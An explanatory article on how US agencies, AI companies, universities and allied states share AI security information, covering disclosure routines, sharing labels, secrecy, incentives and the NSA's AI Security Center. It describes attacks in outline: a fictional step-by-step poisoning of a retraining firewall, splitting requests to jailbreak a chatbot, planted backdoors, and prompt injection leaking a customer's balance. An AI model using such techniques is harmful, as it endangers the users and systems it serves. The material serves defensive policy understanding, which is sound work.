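# How governments, companies, universities and allied states share information about AI security

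## What is shared about AI security, and who shares it

AI security is the work of protecting artificial intelligence systems from people who want to corrupt, misuse or steal them. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and guards the government's most sensitive networks, does this work through its *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The centre's page describes the job as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". A model learns the wrong thing when someone tampers with its training data, does the wrong thing when someone feeds it a misleading input, and reveals the wrong thing when someone coaxes private data out of it. AI models have also become good at finding flaws in ordinary software, and whoever runs the models has to report those flaws to the people who can fix them.

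National security agencies, the companies that build AI models, universities and the governments of allied countries each hold some of the information about AI security. They share it through reports, warnings, joint tests and published guidance, mostly using routines that software makers and national agencies developed long before chatbots existed. Those routines were designed for flaws that someone can fix. Flaws in ordinary software usually can be fixed, but flaws in AI models often cannot, which causes much of the difficulty in sharing.

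### Three kinds of report

Some reports concern a weakness in a model or its training data. *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's technical journal *The Next Wave*, gives a fictional example set in 2027. A military base runs a firewall whose AI model regularly retrains itself on the network traffic it receives. Foreign hackers get a copy and practise on it in their own laboratory. Then, for weeks, they send the base harmless but slightly odd traffic. With each retraining, the model learns to treat a little more of this traffic as normal, until it would let a real attack through. Only the company that makes the firewall can properly fix this, because it controls the retraining process. In the example, the remedy is a step that finds and removes the poisoned data.

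A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards block requests for working attack code, but a student discovers that it provides the code when the request is split into several innocent-looking questions. The developer can respond by training the model further or by adding a filter that screens its inputs and outputs. A filter is quick to change, but it may miss the same request in different wording.

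In the remaining kind of report, AI finds a flaw in other software. For example, a model might read the source code of a program that opens image files and find that a file with a false size in its header makes the program write into memory it should not touch. The program's maintainers would then add a check on the size and release a new version. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes that the owner or producer of widely used software is usually best placed to deal with a bug in it. This is still true when AI finds the bug.

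An engineer who repairs the image program can find the faulty lines, change them and check that everything else still works. A large language model's behaviour comes instead from hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers set during training, and developers can seldom trace a bad answer to a few of them. So they retrain the model on better examples. This may change its behaviour in ways they don't notice, because they can test only a sample of the inputs users might try. If they have published the model for download, the copies people already have remain unchanged. An article by NSA staff in The Next Wave calls this sort of patching very new, and "nothing like the decades-long experience" that industry has with software.

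Many AI vulnerabilities are in the software around a model, and engineers patch those in the usual way. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also change a filter for every user at once, whereas the maintainers of an image program must wait for millions of people to install an update. But a jailbreak is harder to fix completely than to respond to quickly. The developer can rarely be sure that the fix is complete, so it is hard to say when publishing the details becomes safe.

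### What each party knows

An intelligence agency knows about attackers. It may learn from intercepted messages which group is interested in which product, and what the group plans to do with it. Companies know how they built and trained their models, how customers use them, and what looks suspicious in their server logs.

In the firewall story, the NSA's analysts have fragments of intelligence about an unidentified product and some captured network data that at first means little to them. The company knows how the product retrains but doesn't know that anyone is poisoning it. The evaluation team, which includes a few people from allied countries, finds the weakness only after a company representative with a security clearance joins. NSA staff wrote the story to explain their own strategy, so it shows what they hoped for but isn't evidence that the strategy works.

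University researchers develop many of the techniques for attacking and testing models, and they have no product to defend when they report the results. They usually lack access to the inner workings and usage logs of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and to intelligence on who is attacking those models. Allied governments collect their own intelligence, and some have their own laboratories for testing models. An attack that begins in Britain or Australia may appear in that country's government records first.

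A handful of bodies do most of the official work, and several have changed their names:

- The AI Security Center is the NSA's unit for securing AI together with outside partners. The NSA's director founded it in late 2023, and it sorts the threats it discusses with those partners into six categories. By October 2026 it had become the Super Intelligence Security Center.
- CISA protects the networks of US civilian agencies and coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.
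- CAISI, in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. As NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* records, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its page now bears the title NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*; NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is its parent body.
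- UK AISI is the British government body that tests frontier models. It was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when "Security" replaced "Safety" in its name.
- The Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The latest names of the American bodies come from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order defines "Super Intelligence" using US law's existing definition of artificial intelligence, so the new names alone give these bodies no new duties, but they make documents harder to search for. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on federal websites in December.

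### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means telling the maker of a product about a flaw privately, and publishing only after a fix or an agreed date. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has long handled such cases. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes disclosure as a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what to do with the knowledge, who else needs to know, and when. The process ends when no further action is needed and nobody else needs to know.

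The finder of the flaw in the image program, a researcher running an AI model, confirms that the flaw is real and reports it to the vendor, the organisation that makes the product. A good report includes a summary and a small demonstration of the flaw. The vendor should acknowledge the report promptly, for example within two to three business days, according to CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the agency wrote with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The vendor's engineers then reproduce the flaw, judge how much harm it could do, write a fix and let the finder check it. They should also look for other flaws of the same type in the product.

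Both sides keep quiet during this period, which is called the embargo. They agree on its length and extend it if the fix takes longer than expected. When the fix is ready, the vendor releases it with a public notice. Each machine stays vulnerable until the people who run the program install the fix.

A finder and a vendor sometimes need a third party to coordinate between them, because the finder gets no reply, suspects that the same flaw affects a dozen vendors, or disagrees with the vendor about how serious it is. CERT/CC and CISA both take on such cases. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes how CISA's analysts put finder and vendor in touch, preferably on VINCE, a web platform for this purpose. The coordinator also tries to get everyone to publish at the same time, which is the stated goal of CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*.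 If one of twelve vendors publishes early, attackers learn how to break into the products of the other eleven.

The public notice normally carries a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue that gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own identifier, so that a hospital, a security firm and a vendor can be sure they mean the same one. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue the numbers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. CISA and its co-authors want vendors to number even the flaws they discover themselves, and advise against "silent fixes", which repair a flaw without mentioning it. Users are much less likely to install an update if they don't know what it is for. The scheme works well for the image program but badly for a jailbreak of a chatbot, because customers have no version to update and the developer may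 be unable to say that the flaw is fixed.

Embargoes carry a risk that matters for every arrangement between governments and companies. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties know about a flaw and as they have to keep it secret for longer. Others can also find the same flaw during an embargo, so CISA and its co-authors say that a long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk. This argument is stronger when an AI model found the flaw, since anyone with a similar model can repeat the search. If attackers are already using the flaw, that is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

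### Labels and secrets

People who exchange warnings before publication need a way to mark how widely each one may be shared. Most use the Traffic Light Protocol, which a British government centre established in 1999, according to SecurityWeek. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, now maintains it. The current version, set out in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, has four labels and one stricter variant.

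| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it, such as those present at a meeting |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same, and also clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| Clear | Anyone |

If an agency labels a jailbreak warning amber, the AI company that receives it may alert a client whose product depends on the affected model. It needs the agency's agreement to alert a rival laboratory, even one whose model has the same weakness. If the label is green, the company can alert the rival without asking. Who can be warned therefore depends largely on a label that the sender chooses quickly, perhaps out of habit. The labels rely on trust, and CISA points out that, unlike formal classification, they are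 not legally binding.

In the United States, giving classified information to someone without authorisation can be a crime. The recipient needs a security clearance, which requires a background investigation, and a reason to see the particular material. Most engineers at AI companies and most academics have no clearance, and many people in the field are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get one. An agency that wants to warn them can find someone at their organisation who has a clearance, or get someone cleared, but that person, like the company representative in the firewall story, may then be unable to explain to colleagues why they should change the product. The agency can instead write a declassified version.

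A declassified version has to leave out anything that would show the attackers how the agency learned of their plans. If the NSA had published the captured traffic in the firewall story, the hackers would have known somebody was watching their laboratory. The published warning may contain little more than advice to check the retraining data, and a busy engineer has to decide how seriously to take it without seeing the evidence. The government's tests can be secret too. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 directs US agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for AI models (Federal Register, 2026), so a developer without cleared staff may not learn exactly how the government measured its model.

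### Why each party holds back

Besides protecting its sources, an agency may stay silent about a flaw so that it can exploit it. The NSA both gathers foreign intelligence and defends American systems, according to its press release on the disclosure guidance (NSA, 2026). If a foreign ministry uses software with a flaw, the NSA's intelligence staff can benefit until someone fixes it, but its defenders want it fixed because American offices probably use the same software. The same conflict can arise over a weakness in a widely used AI model. When an agency says nothing, outsiders can rarely tell whether it knows nothing or is using what it knows.

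Companies' worries about sharing are legal and commercial. A written account of a weakness may be used as evidence in a lawsuit. It may also show competitors how the safeguards work or give customers a reason to leave. Usage logs contain customers' private information. Some vendors try to control the risk by making researchers sign non-disclosure agreements, but CISA and its co-authors advise against agreements that ban all disclosure.

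Researchers want to publish their findings but fear the legal consequences. Their testing can look like hacking under laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. CISA and its partners acknowledge that people have faced threats for good-faith research, and they recommend that vendors promise in writing not to sue researchers who follow the rules. Academics also benefit from publishing first, which can tempt them to withhold a finding until their paper is ready or to publish before the vendor is ready.

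Allies worry mainly about leaks and about losing control of what they share. A government that tells an ally about a flaw cannot be sure that the ally will keep it secret, or that the ally's own spies will not exploit it. This gives governments a reason to share with only a few allies. The U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* reports that General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, spoke of working with "select foreign partners" when he announced the new centre.

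Even without secrets to protect, companies would face a free-rider problem, because each gains from what others share but pays for what it shares itself. In an invented example, four AI companies have each discovered a different weakness that all four of their models have. Telling the others costs a company $3 million in legal review, staff time and lost sales, and each warning it receives saves it $2 million. If all four share, each saves $6 million from three warnings and pays $3 million, for a gain of $3 million. A company that keeps quiet while the other three share gains the full $6 million, and one that shares while the others keep quiet loses $3 million. Each company is therefore $3 million better off keeping quiet, whatever the others do, so all four keep quiet and together forgo the $12 million they would have gained by sharing.

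The example leaves out things that matter in practice, such as reputation and the favours that companies return over the years, but it helps in judging real arrangements. One remedy is to send warnings only to companies that contribute. With the example's figures, a company would then share if it expected at least two of the others to, so such a club can work once it is running but is hard to start. Another remedy is for a government to share first, since it has no sales to lose. A third is to reduce what companies stand to lose by sharing. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 attempts this by giving legal protection to companies that share information about cyber threats.

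## The NSA's AI Security Center and its exchange of threat information

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023 at the National Press Club in Washington. An internal study the agency had just finished found that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI systems, according to Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center*. Nakasone wanted the centre to bring together the NSA's existing AI security projects. MeriTalk reported that he also promised it would help companies understand the threats to their intellectual property.

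The most detailed account of the centre is "It Takes a Nation", written from inside the agency by Tahira Mammen, Bradford Kline and Benjamin Wall and published in The Next Wave in 2025. It covers roughly the centre's first year and explains the strategy at length, but reports hardly any real cases.

### Where the centre sits and whom it serves

The NSA put the new unit inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which it had created in 2020 to work with private companies, other agencies and foreign partners. Nakasone's reason was that AI security "is principally a cybersecurity responsibility". The AI unit could also start with the Collaboration Center's established contacts and routines. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Collaboration Center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies by September 2024. Mammen, Kline and Wall give this infrastructure much of the credit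 for the launch.

The centre exists mainly to protect national security systems and the defence industrial base. National security systems are the US government's most sensitive systems, including weapons, space platforms and any network that carries classified information. The NSA's director is the "national manager" for their security. The defence industrial base consists of the companies that supply the US military, from aircraft makers to small firms that machine parts. A hospital's chatbot is outside this remit, but the hospital still benefits if the chatbot runs on a widely used model and the centre gets the model's maker to fix a flaw. For that reason the centre concentrates on commercial and open-source AI, which defence companies and the operators of national security systems increasingly buy or download.

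The AI Security Center's staff come from the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate and Research Directorate. They include AI researchers, data scientists, network specialists, threat analysts and staff who work with outside partners. Others come from national laboratories and university-affiliated research centres. The team can examine a model in detail and ask the agency's intelligence staff whether anyone abroad has shown an interest in it.

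### Three lines of work

The centre looks for vulnerabilities in the AI that national security systems use, even when it knows of no adversary who wants to exploit them. Analysts feed a model unusual inputs to see whether it stays accurate and behaves acceptably. They also check for tampering. Someone with access to the model might have planted a backdoor, a hidden change that makes it misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in the input. Ordinary testing will probably miss a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger. This work also covers what attackers can do with AI. In 2025 Mammen and her co-authors were more worried about large numbers of novices attacking at once than about a single hacker using AI to outdo an expert.

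The centre's second group of tasks is to turn information about threats into protection, which the NSA calls "operationalizing" it. The centre has to find the companies, universities and agencies that can act on a warning, compare what each of them has seen, and send out advisories quickly. It is also supposed to track threats that develop slowly and tell everyone affected. It plans to publish what it learns as widely as possible, and it issues much of its guidance jointly with other agencies, such as the advice on securing training data that the NSA announced in May 2025.

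The centre's remaining line of work is secure adoption. People who run military networks need a way to judge the risk of a model before they adopt it. The centre planned to give them methods for assessing risk, datasets for testing security and baseline figures for comparing results. It also wanted to help set formal standards and oversee evaluations of commercial AI products. The evaluations may give companies a reason to cooperate, since a product that does well can be sold to the military.

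Work on one of these tasks can help with the others. If analysts find a backdoor in one model, they can warn its maker and then add a test for similar backdoors to the checks on every model the military buys.

### The AI Threats Information Exchange

The centre set up the AI Threats Information Exchange to share warnings with several partners at once. People from industry, universities and government use it to discuss current and emerging threats and what might reduce the risk. The centre divided the threats into six categories to give participants a common vocabulary. The first four are threats to American AI systems, and the last two are threats from adversaries who use AI.

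| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Model evasion or breakage | A prompt unlike anything in its training gets a chatbot to misbehave |
| Data poisoning | Hackers send crafted traffic to a firewall that learns from what it sees |
| Model inversion, leakage and privacy | Someone reconstructs a training image by querying the model again and again |
| Model management, integrity and assurance | An insider plants a backdoor before the model goes into use |
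| AI-enabled speed, scale and sophistication | A novice breaks into a network with a chatbot as tutor |
| Generated media content | Faked audio and video persuade an employee to transfer a large sum |

The categories depend more on the result of an attack than on the technique. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that gets a language model to do something its operator did not intend. This counts as evasion or breakage if the model then gives faulty output, and as leakage if it reveals private data. A company that finds strange prompts in its logs may not yet know which result the attacker wanted, so two companies could file the same attack under different categories.

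The categories also cover accidents. A chatbot that invents a fact belongs under evasion or breakage, and a careless user who gives a model wrong feedback may poison it unintentionally. Including accidents is sensible because a partner can then report a problem without first proving that somebody caused it on purpose. The evasion category also covers AI systems that act with no human in the loop. The centre returned to that subject in October 2026, when it joined NIST, CISA and others in issuing guidance on AI agents that take harmful actions their users never intended (NSA, 2026). Mammen, Kline and Wall admit that some threats don't fit neatly into any of the six categories, and they expect the list to change.

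The article gives much less detail about how the exchange operates. It names no participants and describes no real threat that any of them shared. It also omits how often they meet, how widely they may share what they hear, and whether a company that contributes nothing may attend. These terms matter because a company that discloses a weakness in front of its rivals takes the same commercial risk that discourages disclosure in the invented case of the four AI companies. It might speak more freely if it could tell the NSA alone and the NSA then warned the others without naming it, but the article doesn't indicate whether the centre offers this.

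### The poisoned firewall, step by step

Mammen, Kline and Wall illustrate their strategy with the fictional firewall of 2027, whose model retrains on the traffic it receives. This is dangerous because hackers can use harmless traffic to change what the firewall blocks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores all traffic for oddness and blocks anything above 50. Every week it retrains and sets the new limit 5 points above the highest score it let in. Normal traffic never scores more than 45, so the limit stays at 50. Then hackers send harmless traffic that scores 49, which raises the limit to 54. The next week they send traffic that scores 53, which raises it to 58. At 4 points a week, the limit reaches 82 after eight weeks, and an attack that scores 80 gets through. The hackers can work this out in advance on their own copy of the firewall.

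The NSA first learns of the plan from fragments of intelligence. A foreign group has obtained an intrusion-detection system, the part of a firewall that recognises attacks, and wants to know whether it can poison the system. Many companies make such systems, so the NSA doesn't yet know which one to warn. Then new intercepts identify the product. They also contain network data that Vijay Lent, the intelligence officer who receives them, doesn't understand. He calls Diane Gar, a threat analyst at the centre, and her team recognises the data as samples of harmless traffic together with the hackers' altered versions. This works only if the NSA intercepts the right messages, which it can't count on, and if Lent is free to show them to colleagues who understand how poisoning works, which it can arrange.

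Gar tells the centre's director, who will want to talk to the company. The centre already has a partnership with it. If the company were a start-up that had never dealt with the NSA, the staff would have to find the right person, convince them that the call was genuine and agree on what the company could repeat. The company also has an employee with a security clearance who can join the investigation. If it had none, the background check might take longer than the attack, which needs only a few weeks.

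An evaluation team now tries to reproduce the poisoning. It consists of government staff and contractors, a few people from allied countries and the company's employee, who knows how the product works inside. They use AI to automate some of the testing and try whatever seems remotely possible. Within days they confirm that the attack would work and find a way to identify and remove the poisoned data before the model retrains. The team needs a working copy of the firewall and detailed knowledge of its retraining to do this. The allied members also need permission to see American intelligence, and presumably the company's agreement to share its secrets with them. The article mentions neither, and doesn't identify the allies who took part.

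The team has only a proof of concept. The company turns it into working code, retrains the model and sends updates to its customers, including numerous military bases. This requires a vendor that controls the model, has available engineers and can reach everyone who uses the product. If a contractor had downloaded an open model and adapted it for the base, the original developer could not have pushed a fix to it. In the story, the hackers attack several weeks later, intending to cut off the fuel for the base's missiles, and the firewall blocks the attack.

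This ending requires that the intelligence arrive in time to be used, that nobody at the NSA suggest keeping the weakness secret even though some foreign government might run the same firewall, that the company's lawyers raise no objection, and that the fix have no side effects. With the invented scores, the simplest fix would be to discard all traffic scoring above 45 before each retraining, which would hold the limit at 50. But the firewall could then no longer adapt to gradual changes in a legitimate program's traffic, which is why the company had it retrain. The hard part of the repair is distinguishing those changes from an attacker's traffic, and the article gives no details of how the team does this.

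No one in the story warns other manufacturers either, so the case stays between the NSA and one company. Any firewall that retrains on live traffic could have a similar weakness. The AI Threats Information Exchange seems designed for this kind of news, but it is not used. Allied staff help find the flaw, but readers never learn whether the allied governments use the product or receive the update.

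### Real cases and real partners

The closest real case to the fictional firewall story does not involve AI, as far as the public account shows. Jami Wise, deputy chief of the NSA's China Strategy Center, described it at a conference in September 2024, The Washington Times reported. The NSA knew that hackers were targeting a specific capability offered by one of the Collaboration Center's partners. It bought one of the devices for its own experts to examine and, at the same time, worked with four companies to reduce the threat. As in the firewall story, the NSA had intelligence about an attacker, an existing partner and a copy of the product to study. The real case was better in one respect, because more than one company took part. But Wise spoke only of trying to mitigate the problem, and the newspaper named neither the device nor the companies, so it is impossible to say how well the effort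 worked.

The NSA chose to partner with few AI companies. Kristina Walter, who had taken over the Collaboration Center that June, told the newspaper, "We're really focused on quality over quantity there." Her team wanted to tell the big frontier companies what it knew about governments that attack or misuse AI, so that the companies could disrupt the activity at scale. This is reasonable, because a warning to a company with very many users protects far more people than one to a small developer, and a secret is easier to keep among five firms than among a thousand. But small developers must make do with published guidance, even though Mammen, Kline and Wall list start-ups among the firms the centre wants to help.

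Walter would not say which AI companies these were, only that the choice depended on who would have the greatest effect on national security. She also said that the Collaboration Center's work with companies has no role in American offensive operations. That assurance matters to any company that tells the NSA about an unfixed weakness, but the company has no obvious way to check it. Companies have had another reason for caution since June 2026, because the agency to which they report problems now also judges their products. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as covered frontier models.

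Walter expected the NSA and the AI companies to publish advisories together, as the NSA already did with other US agencies and foreign allies. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on the kind of threat she had in mind, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), but without any companies as co-authors. It concerns distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to someone else's model and trains its own on the answers. The agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies bought subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and sent requests through proxies to get around geographic restrictions, switching routes when an American company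 blocked one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said early in 2026 that Chinese firms were distilling their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, five months before the advisory, the White House promised in a memo that the government would share information about foreign distillation campaigns with American AI companies, as Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* reported.

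Much of the evidence in the advisory probably came from the companies, because the questions and answers pass through their servers. The agencies' judgement that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns looks more like an intelligence service's contribution. The advisory is labelled "clear", so developers with no contacts at the NSA can read it and look for the same patterns in their own logs. Its value to the large laboratories is harder to judge, because outsiders do not know what the NSA had already told them privately.

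### What the law requires

In December 2024, Congress gave the existing centre a basis in law. The text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, under the title *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*. The section requires the NSA to have such a centre inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and gives it two tasks. The centre must develop guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence", which means techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or for learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine its security. It must also promote secure adoption of AI among those who manage national security systems and in the defence industrial base. The director may add other functions.

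A year later, Congress also required the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft by hostile states, as set out in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The agency must identify both weaknesses in advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain that an adversary would gain most from accessing. Companies and research bodies may take part voluntarily, and the NSA can lend them computing power. The director decides whether to issue the guidance publicly or in classified form.

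Neither section requires the NSA to warn a company about a particular threat, and neither mentions the AI Threats Information Exchange or allied governments. A future director could therefore end the exchange without asking Congress. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, however, calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and better protection of frontier models, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

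An earlier Senate draft would have opened the centre to more researchers. Under the text in AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), the NSA would have run a subsidised test bed where academic and private researchers could study companies' models in a secure setting, if the companies agreed. The NSA could have restricted what the researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. Congress dropped the test bed from the final law, removing the clearest chance for independent researchers to see some of the centre's work and report on it.

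### A new name and an uncertain place

The centre was renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center because President Trump dislikes the word "artificial". He told the United Nations in September 2026 that it made the technology seem "fake", as Lee (2026) reported in *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’*. The NSA page for the renamed centre still uses Nakasone's 2023 definition of AI security almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". According to the page, the centre will counter vulnerabilities that affect allies as well as the United States. Nakasone explicitly mentioned foreign partners in 2023, but the page lists the centre's collaborators only as industry, academia, the intelligence agencies and "other government partners".

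A reorganisation of the NSA may matter more. General Joshua Rudd, the director since March 2026, is replacing the agency's directorates with five "mission centers" for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). Matishak's anonymous sources expected the new structure to be fully working by January 2027 but didn't know what would happen to the Collaboration Center.

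In October the NSA's website still listed the AI unit under the Collaboration Center. The unit could fit in either the cybersecurity or the AI mission center, and the choice might affect how close it stays to the companies. But the 2024 law places the unit in the Collaboration Center, so Rudd would probably need Congress to amend the law if he abolished that center.

### How little outsiders can check

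The public laws, guidance and few available interviews don't show which AI companies receive the NSA's warnings, how many warnings they have received or whether a warning has led any of them to change a model. The account in The Next Wave gives no such figures for the first year, and the only AI vulnerability it describes from discovery to repair is fictional.

The NSA has two good reasons for secrecy. It has to protect its intelligence sources, and it has to protect what companies tell it about how they build and train their models, because they would stop sharing if that information leaked. Walter played down a third possible reason, that working with the NSA could make companies targets, saying that foreign hackers attack them either way. The agency could still publish totals, such as the number of warnings it sent in a year and the share that led to a fix.

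On 8 December 2026, during a dispute over AI research in cryptography, the NSA announced that it was working with AI laboratories because foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow that research.

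Members of Congress can ask for more information in private, but the 2024 law requires a report on the centre's effectiveness only if the director wants to close it. The director may close it no earlier than December 2027 and must send the report to the intelligence committees at least six months beforehand.

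## Universities and research laboratories as partners in AI security

Universities still work with security agencies, although Congress dropped the NSA test bed that would have let outside researchers study companies' models. Agencies pay for academic research, or bring academics in for a summer to work on the agencies' problems. An institute at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh takes reports of flaws from anyone and tries to get the affected companies to fix them. Many people who find weaknesses in AI models have no arrangement with an agency or a company, and they have the most trouble getting anyone to act.

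### Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research

The British government announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024. The minister announcing it spoke of a "new AI arms race" (LASR, 2024).

Plexal, an innovation company that helps run the laboratory, lists the other founding partners. They include GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, and GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre. The government partners also include the Foreign Office, the science department, the military's research laboratory and UK AISI. The academic partners are the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI. No company that builds frontier models is on the list, so if LASR finds a weakness in such a model, it has to go outside the founding group to get the model changed.

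The UK government put £8.22 million into the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), according to the University of Oxford (2024). Oxford, Queen's, the Turing Institute and Plexal deliver the work. UKAuthority's *Government sets up laboratory for AI security research* describes a "catalytic" model, in which the government invests first and invites industry to add more. LASR also aims to commercialise its results. Industry money would pay for more research, but a company that has paid for a result may want to sell it before its rivals see it.

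UKAuthority reported that LASR also planned to work with like-minded countries, starting with the Five Eyes. This is more specific than Nakasone's "select foreign partners", but it leaves open what LASR would tell the allies and when.

Oxford's part includes research on AI supply chains and on how ready countries are to defend their AI, according to the University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research*. An AI supply chain is the models, datasets and software that a firm takes from others to build its own product, any of which may introduce a weakness. Plexal's *LASR work commences* describes a joint event that the partners held to bring together industry, academics and government experts. All these accounts cover plans and first steps, and they don't show whether LASR has found a weakness in a real product, told the maker or passed the finding to an ally.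 Some of that work may never become public because GCHQ is a partner.

### Carnegie Mellon's AI response team

Since 1988, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has run CERT/CC, which the university calls the world's first computer security incident response team. In its 2021 slides *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, the institute considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers.

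In the summer of 2023, researchers at the institute decided that AI needed its own response team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team's job is to work out how to respond to attacks on AI systems and to coordinate the people who have to respond. The team now reviews AI reports with CERT/CC. If a report warrants action, they contact the affected developers, vendors and integrators (firms that build other companies' models into their own products). They can also issue a CVE number and a public note.

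Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, has found that people often report a flaw to a single vendor. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, she says the finder is "not looking across all the vendors." The coordinator is responsible for checking which other vendors have the same weakness.

### Why AI reports fit badly

Ordinary disclosure assumes that the finder can name a vendor, a version and a defect. AI reports often fall short on all of these.

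Suppose a bank's chatbot reads a malicious web page and then reveals a customer's balance. The bank wrote the chatbot's instructions, a software firm built the application and an AI company trained the model. Each can plausibly say that one of the others should fix the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on why established disclosure practices suit AI poorly, includes among the hard problems deciding who is responsible and protecting the intellectual property in a model or its data when someone reports an incident.

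The version of a model that has a flaw is hard to identify because companies sell each model in many forms. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes. People reach it through a website, a programming interface or another firm's product. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the access route and the user's location. Of these details, most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

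People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Everyone accepts that an image program shouldn't write to memory it isn't allowed to use, but whether a chatbot's rude or dangerous answer is a security flaw depends on what the developer promised and who is judging. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) wanted disclosure to cover more than security vulnerabilities. Longpre and colleagues likewise define a flaw as anything that allows a violation of a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

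Vendors mostly take a narrower view. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 had no reporting channel and only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. In the minority of policies that discuss AI, stealing a model by querying it was in scope 90% of the time and prompt injection 71%, but jailbreaks only 27% and hallucinations 17%.

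There is a case for the vendors' position. Piao and colleagues describe a school of thought in which only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works on a database or a language model. Existing channels can handle such a leak without new rules. But this approach leaves out many jailbreaks, which leak no data and cause harm later through what the user does with the answer. Most of the 320 public incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with the policies involved harmful or misleading content, which technical disclosure programmes tend to exclude.

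### A flaw that found its vendors and one that did not

CERT/CC's methods work fairly well when the weakness is in the equipment a model runs on. In 2023 Tyler Sorensen, an assistant professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who also worked for the security firm Trail of Bits, found that some graphics processors fail to clear a small working memory between programs, so one program can read what another left behind. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) reports that one AMD card leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran a job, which added up to about 181 megabytes for each question to a language model. This was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high precision.

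CERT/CC began contacting the chip makers on 11 September 2023, and Trail of Bits disclosed the flaw on 16 January 2024, after an embargo of about four months. SC Media reported that the makers' responses were uneven. Nvidia's and Arm's chips were unaffected. Intel didn't reply, although the one Intel chip known to have been tested was also unaffected. AMD published a list of affected products on the day of the disclosure but promised mitigations only from March. Users of unpatched chips would have had to change every program that used the memory so that it overwrote its data with zeros. Still, the flaw had a CVE number, and the chips had identifiable makers who could test them.

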